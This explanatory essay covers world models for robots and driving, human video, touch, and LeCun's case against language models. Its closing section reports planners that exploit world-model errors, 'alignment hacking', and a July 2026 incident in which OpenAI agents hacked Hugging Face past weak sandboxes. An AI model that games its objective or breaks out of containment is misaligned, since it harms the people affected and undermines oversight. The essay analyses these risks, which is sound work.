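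$$c_t = g(x_{1:t}, x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_{1:t}, c_t)$$

Genie allowed only eight codes, too few to describe the whole picture. Each code came to stand for whatever best explained the change between frames, usually a move by the character. After training, a player chose the codes directly.

The codes come without names, so the player has to try each one to see what it does. A robot needs a translation from codes to motor commands, which requires some action-labelled data. The method also suits platform games unusually well, because the camera behaves predictably and most of what changes is the character. *VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in film shot by a person walking around a kitchen, the largest change between frames is often the movement of the camera, so the code describes that instead. A code with more capacity can also store the next frame itself,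 which makes the reconstruction excellent but the "action" meaningless. This creates a trade-off for robots, because their continuous movements need a richer code than eight buttons do, but a richer code can more easily store the next frame.

An inverse-dynamics model learns from a limited set of recordings with known actions to identify the action taken between two observed frames, and then labels other video. For its Video PreTraining project (2022), OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft and logged their keyboard and mouse inputs. It trained an inverse-dynamics model on roughly 2,000 hours of these recordings, used it to label 70,000 hours of web video, and then trained a policy to imitate the labelled players. Identifying a past action is easier than choosing one because later frames show the result. For example, if a block has just broken, the player was probably hitting it.

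An inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from video, can learn from a small labelled set and then label much more video, provided that the unlabelled video shows the same kind of body. Minecraft meets this condition because every player has the same body and the same keys. A model trained on one robot arm, however, has no command to assign to the movement of a human wrist, and a firm grip and a loose one can look identical on film.

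### Practice inside a learned model

A robot can also learn what its actions do by trying them. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn more reward, and in the model-based version much of the practice takes place in a learned model. Training starts from a recorded situation. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state, another network estimates the reward, and the cycle repeats. The program then changes the policy to increase

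$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, usually just below one, makes later rewards count for less. V-JEPA 2-AC searches through possible actions each time it moves. Here the searching happens during training, so the finished policy can act quickly.

The best test so far of how many action labels a world model needs comes from work on Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent that practised only inside its world model. In a separate experiment, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of gameplay video but gave it the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours. When given new actions, its predictions reached 85% of the fully labelled model's quality on one measure of image accuracy and equalled it on another. When the labels came only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model still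 responded to actions fairly well in two other regions with different scenery and materials.

That is good evidence that video plus a little action-labelled data can be enough, at least for prediction in one game. The agent, however, used the labels for all 2,541 hours. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. It is still unclear whether an agent with 100 labelled hours could do as well.

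Levine told Patel that experience a system generates for itself lets it rehearse and compare options but adds no new information about the world, which has to come from outside the system. He observed in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data* (2026) that most robot learning still relies on human demonstrations. He wants robots to improve from their own attempts on the job, because that data would also include failures that a careful operator avoids.

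### What human video adds

Physical Intelligence tested Levine's prediction in December 2025. Its researchers filmed people doing household tasks, tracked their hands in three dimensions and treated the hand movements as the actions of another kind of robot. They then trained the company's $\pi_{0.5}$ model on the films and robot recordings together. The tests covered four situations that appeared only in the human films. In one, the robot recordings showed eggs being put into cartons, but only the human films showed them being sorted by colour.

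Adding the human films nearly doubled performance in those situations when the model had first trained on a sufficiently varied collection of robot data, but barely helped when it had little or no such training. This result fits Levine's account well, though it comes from his own company. It also counts against the idea that human video could replace robot experience, because in this case the model needed robot experience to make use of the video. The films were also very different from raw YouTube footage, since the hand tracking supplied approximate actions.

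VLA-JEPA learns from human video without hand tracking. Sun and colleagues feed the current camera images and a written instruction to a vision-language model, which outputs latent actions. A predictor uses these to forecast a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder's representations of later frames. The later frames serve only as targets, so the model cannot copy them into the latent actions. For robot recordings, the team adds a second loss that trains the model to produce the real movements. They trained the model on 220,000 short clips of human hands and 76,000 recordings from Droid.

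Sun and colleagues also trained a version without the human clips. These are the success rates in simulation:

| Test | With human video | Without |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (familiar conditions) | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered camera, lighting, layout and so on) | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 65.2% | 78.4% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 57.3% | 57.3% |

Human video helped most when conditions changed. When the camera was moved, for example, success rose from 40.3% to 63.3%. On the Google robot, however, it lowered success at placing objects from 86.1% to 49.1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that human video makes existing skills more robust but does not teach new movements, because it contains no robot trajectories.

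On a real Franka arm, VLA-JEPA reopened the gripper and tried again after a failed grasp, which $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ did not do. Sun and colleagues credit the human videos used in training, because people often retry a grasp on film and robot demonstrations rarely include this. That is plausible, but the three models also differ in design and in their other training data. The robot could already open and close its gripper, so the videos would have taught it when to do so.

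Mixing data sources has since become normal. *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, combined robot recordings, human video and synthetic data. Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.7}$ (2026) was trained on human video, recordings from many kinds of robot, and its own robots' failures. It matches more specialised models on tasks that need fine handling, and it can combine skills in ways it wasn't trained on. These results are among the strongest for any system that learns partly from human video, but they don't show how much the video contributed.

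### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including humanoids, thinks that most of these data leave out the main thing, touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticises Figure and Tesla's attempts to teach their humanoids skilled handwork from videos of people. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and needs about four times as long, although she can still see what she is doing. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and video records none of their signals.

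Brooks also argues that speech and image recognition built on decades of work on how to capture and transmit the signal, and that nobody has done this work for touch. Speech recognition learned from sound that engineers had already divided into frequency bands, using methods developed for the telephone. Image recognition relied on cameras and on networks modelled partly on animal vision. He adds that a policy mapping each sensor reading to a movement may be the wrong thing to learn, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

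The match experiment is not decisive, because the woman did light the match, slowly, using vision and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a robot trained on film would lack. Brooks also accepts that robots can fold towels without touch, since errors of a centimetre or more don't matter and a camera can show whether the grip has held. The disagreement is therefore about how much useful work is like folding towels rather than lighting matches.

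Some contact information is available without artificial skin. Policies that are given the intended point of contact instead of a vague verbal instruction have learned to pick up objects and open doors and drawers in unfamiliar places from 23 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers, and they did better than $\pi_{0.5}$. These are still easy tasks for a hand. Another approach is to record the forces. The RAI Institute describes handheld grippers with force sensors, and Brooks praises an MIT device that mounts a touch-sensing robot hand alongside the operator's own. Both groups accept his point that the data need to change.

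His objection also applies to much of Levine's preferred data, because recordings of remotely controlled robots contain no touch data if the robots lack force sensors. The objection is weaker as a forecast, because the evidence on touch does not settle when useful humanoids will arrive. Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, while Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia calling the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem". Both have a commercial interest in the question, since Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and Nvidia sells chips.

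### Policies that predict as they act

A VLA starts from a model of images and text, which knows what a drawer is called but has seen little of how one opens. World action models start from a video generator instead. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, define one as a policy that couples its choice of actions with a prediction of what it will observe:

$$(v, m) \sim p_\psi(v, m \mid o_t, c)$$

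The model takes the current observation $o_t$ and an instruction $c$, and produces a short predicted future $v$ and the matching movements $m$.

The simplest kind of world action model works in two stages. A video generator makes a clip of the task being done, and an inverse-dynamics model infers the movements that would take the robot from one frame to the next. The generator can learn from web video, and only the inverse-dynamics model needs action labels. But if the clip shows a cup sliding into the gripper by itself, the inverse-dynamics model will still output movements to match it. Other designs generate video and actions together, or save time by using the generator's internal features without finishing the clip. None of these designs has to compare alternatives. They can generate a single future and act on it, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the result of each of hundreds of actions.

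Nvidia's DreamZero (February 2026) provides the most direct comparison with VLAs. Its 14-billion-parameter network, built on a video generator, produces video and actions together. In real-robot tests with new tasks or surroundings, it did more than twice as well as leading VLAs trained on the same robot data. It updated its actions about seven times a second, which largely answers the objection that generating video is too slow for control. The networks differed in size and earlier training, so predicting video may not have caused the whole gain.

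DreamZero also benefited from video without action labels. Ten to twenty minutes of footage of people or a different robot doing a task improved its performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. Like $\pi_{0.5}$, though, it had first learned from robot recordings how to turn a predicted future into movement.

### Driving

Car makers have far more action-labelled video than robot laboratories do, because a car can log its steering, braking and speed while its cameras run. Three companies now use this video to build world models. Waymo's model, announced in February 2026, is adapted from Genie 3 and generates readings for cameras and lidar, the laser sensor its cars use to measure distance. Engineers can change what the car does, or add a tornado or a stray elephant to the scene, to test how the driving software responds. Wayve's GAIA models generate driving scenes from actions,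 text and earlier video, largely to test its software in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. Tesla's simulator generates the views from all of a car's cameras as the driving software steers, and the company uses it for testing and training.

In these uses, the world model mostly serves to test a separate policy that drives the car. Waymo's tornado example supports the modest claim for web video, since its fleet has almost never encountered a tornado and the knowledge had to come from Genie 3's earlier training. But the model learned how to respond to steering from logs that pair video with recorded driving. Driving is also a relatively easy case for learning from cameras. A car is controlled by steering and speed, its motion shifts the whole picture, and it should touch nothing but the road. A robot hand has many joints, can hide the object it is holding from the camera, and works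 by touching things.

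## Whether language models alone can lead to general AI

Many people who build world models want them for more than robots, and expect large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, to fall short of general AI. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and later training teaches it to answer questions and use software. In February 2023 LeCun wrote on Twitter that such models are an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. By April 2026 he was calling the idea that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", and saying that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on it (Brown University, 2026).

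LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after twelve years, to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs in Paris. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he left because Meta had turned towards catching up on language models. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion to build world models based on JEPA, but it has not announced a product. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun's case therefore still rests on his arguments and on research done mostly at Meta. He set out much of his case in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

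### What a child sees

Dawid and LeCun (2023) summarise that paper in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. They argue that language models know only what people have written down, and that text is unlikely to describe every experiment a person or animal can do in the physical world. Babies learn within about six months that objects are solid and still exist when hidden, long before they can talk.

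LeCun supports this with an estimate. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^6) \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

A leading language model trains on some 30 trillion tokens, which TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* converts to about $10^{14}$ bytes, or nearly all the freely available text on the internet. A small child has taken in as much data through the eyes. The estimate for the child is rough, since in early 2024 LeCun put the rate of visual input at 20 megabytes a second, which made the child's total ten times larger.

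Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, which is why software can compress video so heavily. LeCun replies that this redundancy is useful, because self-supervised learning can predict the hidden part of a scene only if it is related to the visible part. He is right, but the redundancy still weakens a comparison based on bytes. A page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of work into a few kilobytes, far less data than a screen of random static, which contains nothing to learn.

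Children born blind are hard to reconcile with the estimate, because they grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else without the visual data. They still have touch, hearing and their own movements, so they are not evidence that text is enough. V-JEPA 2 poses the opposite problem, because it trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake but cannot do what a four-year-old does. Its video was different from what a child sees, but the gap does not seem to come from too little visual data.

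The premise is also less accurate now, because leading language models learn from images and video too. LeCun acknowledged this in Seoul in October 2026, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), but said the models still lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. His co-founder Pascale Fung supported this view with test results, which are reproduced in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. On PhysBench, a set of 10,000 questions about physical objects and scenes, people scored 95.9% and vision-language models about 50%. On PAI-Bench, which uses videos of robots and driving, people scored 93.2% and the models about 65%. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can spot physically impossible events, generative models scored at most 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%. JEPA models did better but were also well below people. Some of the models tested,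 such as GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Errors that add up

In 2023 LeCun also argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course for good. If the errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is about 37%. With 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%.

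The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions that errors are independent and permanent are wrong. Errors cluster at the few difficult decisions in an answer, and a model can detect and correct its mistakes. If it corrects nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate in the example falls to 0.001 and the chance of a correct 100-token answer rises to 90%.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Even at one uncorrected error per million lines, LeCun's formula would give such a proof about a one in 24 million chance of being correct. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several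 proof-checkers and found every step valid. This is possible because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can then try again.

Errors also compound in the rollouts of world models, and model-predictive control is a similar remedy. Compounding error is therefore a reason to check each step with either kind of model. It is more serious for robots only because some physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone, whereas Alpöge could delete a bad line of Lean.

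### Planning and proof

Dawid and LeCun wrote in 2023 that most machine-learning systems perform a fixed number of computing steps between input and output and "cannot reason or plan". LeCun uses "planning" to mean the kind of search that V-JEPA 2-AC does.

The fixed number of steps applies to a single token. A model that writes out its reasoning can spend more tokens on a harder problem, and can try an approach and abandon it. In 2026, systems built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of these systems, writes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that AI could not have found the proof on its own and that the result does not mean general AI has arrived. He points out that Alpöge guided Claude for months. These points are fair, but the claim that such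 models cannot reason or plan no longer holds for mathematics and software.

LeCun said in Seoul that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, but he conceded exceptions in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He explained that code and mathematics consist of fairly predictable sequences, whereas most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he used driving as a comparison, saying that a teenager learns it in a few hours of practice, yet no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere.

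Another explanation is that code and proofs are easy to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A proof-checker can reject a million bad attempts without harm to anyone, but there is no comparable way to check whether a gripper will hold a wet plate. The robot has to try it in real time, or rely on a simulator or a world model that may be wrong. The proof is therefore little evidence about physical skill, and it doesn't undermine LeCun's observation that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do.

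Yudkowsky also counts making AI better at making AI as something that can be tested. If he is right, language models could lead to capable robots by writing the simulators and inventing the training methods, without controlling any robots themselves. LeCun could then be wrong that language models are a detour on the way to general AI, even if he is right that it needs a world model.

### World models inside language models

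A language model might learn a world model because having one helps it predict text. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

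To find out whether the network kept track of the board, researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that predict what is on each square from the network's internal activations. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites later work in which linear probes recovered the board with more than 99% accuracy. A linear probe is too simple to compute the position itself, so the network must already have stored the board in an accessible form. Probes can't show whether the network uses what it has stored, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations to flip a disc in its internal board. The network's predicted moves changed to match, even when no legal game could have produced the new position.

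Larger models contain similar structure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes can read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal representations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Representing where cities are is still far from predicting how a cup will tip. *From Tokens to States* concludes that language models are very restricted world models whose only actions are tokens.

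Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a network's internal model of the world can be much worse than its predictions suggest. In 2024 they trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

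Their 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planets. The team trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted future positions very accurately, then trained it further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law the force between two bodies is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A program that searched for the simplest formula matching the network's forces found nonsense instead, and a different formula for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned ways of continuing particular orbits with no common law behind them.

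The network in the orbit experiment was trained on coordinates, not words, although the result is often treated as evidence against language models. The result is just as much evidence against the hope that a machine will discover physical laws by watching. It resembles the finding that video generators copy the nearest training example when a ball moves at an unfamiliar speed. Predicting orbits also doesn't require a law of force, since Kepler described them decades before Newton explained them. The taxi experiment is more relevant to robots, because they will constantly encounter unexpected obstacles similar to a closed street.

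Work from 2026 suggests that a language model can learn an internal model without being able to use it reliably. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested what happens when a prompt gives familiar words new meanings, such as positions in an invented space. The internal representations of open-weight models came to reflect the new meanings, but the models struggled to use them, even to predict the next token. Frontier reasoning models could sometimes use the new meanings, though imperfectly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) finds that a few worked examples in the prompt help, so some of the failures come from how a model is prompted. Language models evidently learn partial world models, but whether these hold up when conditions change is still an open question, and the evidence is mostly discouraging.

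### Experience and space

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also thinks language models are on the wrong path, but for a different reason. He and David Silver argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems trained on human data cannot go far beyond what humans know. They say an agent should learn continuously from the results of its own actions, with rewards from its surroundings rather than from a person's opinion of its answers. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, it has no real goal because predicting a token changes nothing in the world.

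Learning from passive video has the same shortcomings. V-JEPA 2's encoder had no goal while it trained on YouTube, and it couldn't act to test its guesses. LeCun accepts much of this criticism. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that systems which learn only by observation struggle to distinguish correlation from causation, and that their representations aren't connected to the ability to act. Learning by action solves these problems but takes a great many trials and needs a well-defined reward.

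Dupoux and colleagues propose combining learning from observation with learning from action. Observation would give the agent compact representations and predictions, so that it has fewer actions to try, while acting would give it more informative data than a fixed collection of video. A third component would control when the agent watches, acts or replays memories, which engineers now do by designing each stage of training. The proposal is a blueprint without experiments, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

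LeCun and Sutton still disagree about how much of a system's learning should come from reinforcement. Dawid and LeCun compare self-supervised learning to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top, because a reward carries only a few bits of information per attempt. Developers of language models have moved towards Sutton's view and now use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This narrow kind of experience probably helps explain why these are the subjects in which the models go beyond existing human knowledge. But Dupoux and colleagues note that current models learn essentially nothing once they are in use, which is a large part of Sutton's objection.

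Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, thinks the missing ability is spatial intelligence. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), she writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time. *Atlas* (2026) introduces World Labs' main attempt to build spatial intelligence. Atlas takes in text, images, video and 3D data, and assigns each image a position in space. It can then generate up to a minute of video of the scene from any camera angle, or an explicit 3D model. Two or three photographs are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and Atlas invents whatever they don't show.

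World Labs wants such models to help robots plan, but so far the user mainly controls the camera. Atlas can show what is behind a cup, but a robot also needs to know what happens when it pushes the cup. Atlas's clearest use in robotics is to turn real places into simulations where robots can practise. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs in September 2026, and Li is to become its chief scientist.

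### Systems that combine the two

Few of the robots and simulators now in use fit either side of this argument. VLAs build on language models, and Cosmos 3 and Genie 4 both pair video generation with a reasoning model. Even at AMI Labs, researcher Quentin Garrido suggested in October 2026 that factory robots should combine a VLA with a world model, according to *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026). The VLA could generate a few sensible movements for the world model to compare, so that it would not have to search through thousands of random ones.

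All of these systems learn from images, video or robot data as well as text, which suggests that text alone is not enough. Engineers also keep finding uses for language models inside world-model systems, which is just as much evidence against calling language models a dead end. Much of the remaining dispute is about which component will do the planning.

### Guardrails as costs

LeCun also claims that his design would be safer. In January 2026 he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). Developers make a language model safer mainly by fine-tuning, which makes harmful answers less likely but leaves open the chance that an unusual prompt will produce one. LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design", in the words of a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He calls this objective-driven AI. The planner minimises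 a total cost, which in simplified form is

$$\hat{a}_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \left[ C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_k \lambda_k\, G_k(\hat{s}_t) \right]$$

The first term measures how far the predicted final state $\hat{s}_T$ is from completing the task. Each $G_k$ is a guardrail, a cost that rises when a predicted state breaks a rule, and $\lambda_k$ sets its weight. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail against moving a knife quickly near a person. The planner would then reject any plan predicted to do so, whatever the robot's instructions. In the 2022 design, the basic costs are hard-wired, so training cannot alter them. Engineers could inspect and change the guardrails without retraining the world model, which is an advantage over fine-tuning.

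The guardrail costs $G_k$ are hard to write. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design will be controllable only if someone solves a hard problem with these built-in costs. LeCun's paper suggests that they could include social drives akin to empathy, but nobody knows how to write "do not hurt people" as a function of the numbers in a learned representation. The encoder may also discard information that a guardrail needs, such as the presence of a person's hand. H-JEPA's early encoder discarded the robot's own arm.

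A planner can also exploit errors in its world model. It searches for the plan with the best predicted score, and a mistaken prediction can give a dangerous plan a good score. Suppose the model wrongly rates one plan in a thousand as both safe and excellent. A system that tries a single plan will rarely encounter the error, but V-JEPA 2-AC's planner scores 8,000 candidates for each action, so it would find about eight such plans and rank them above the sound ones. A more thorough search makes this worse unless the model can also detect where its predictions are unreliable.

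LeCun concedes part of this. He and his co-authors warn of "alignment hacking", in which an agent that pursues internal signals such as curiosity harms itself or others, much as animals can become addicted. They suggest auditing the component that controls learning and being able to override it. He was more dismissive in Seoul, where he said that AI improves gradually and that, with proper standards, developing it is safer than building jet aircraft. But engineers made jets safe by studying failures and correcting the design, which works only if they can tell what went wrong and the early failures don't do too much harm.

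LeCun's comments on a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, show the same difficulty. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". A planner with a badly written objective would also do exactly what it was asked to do, and it too would need a sandbox that works.
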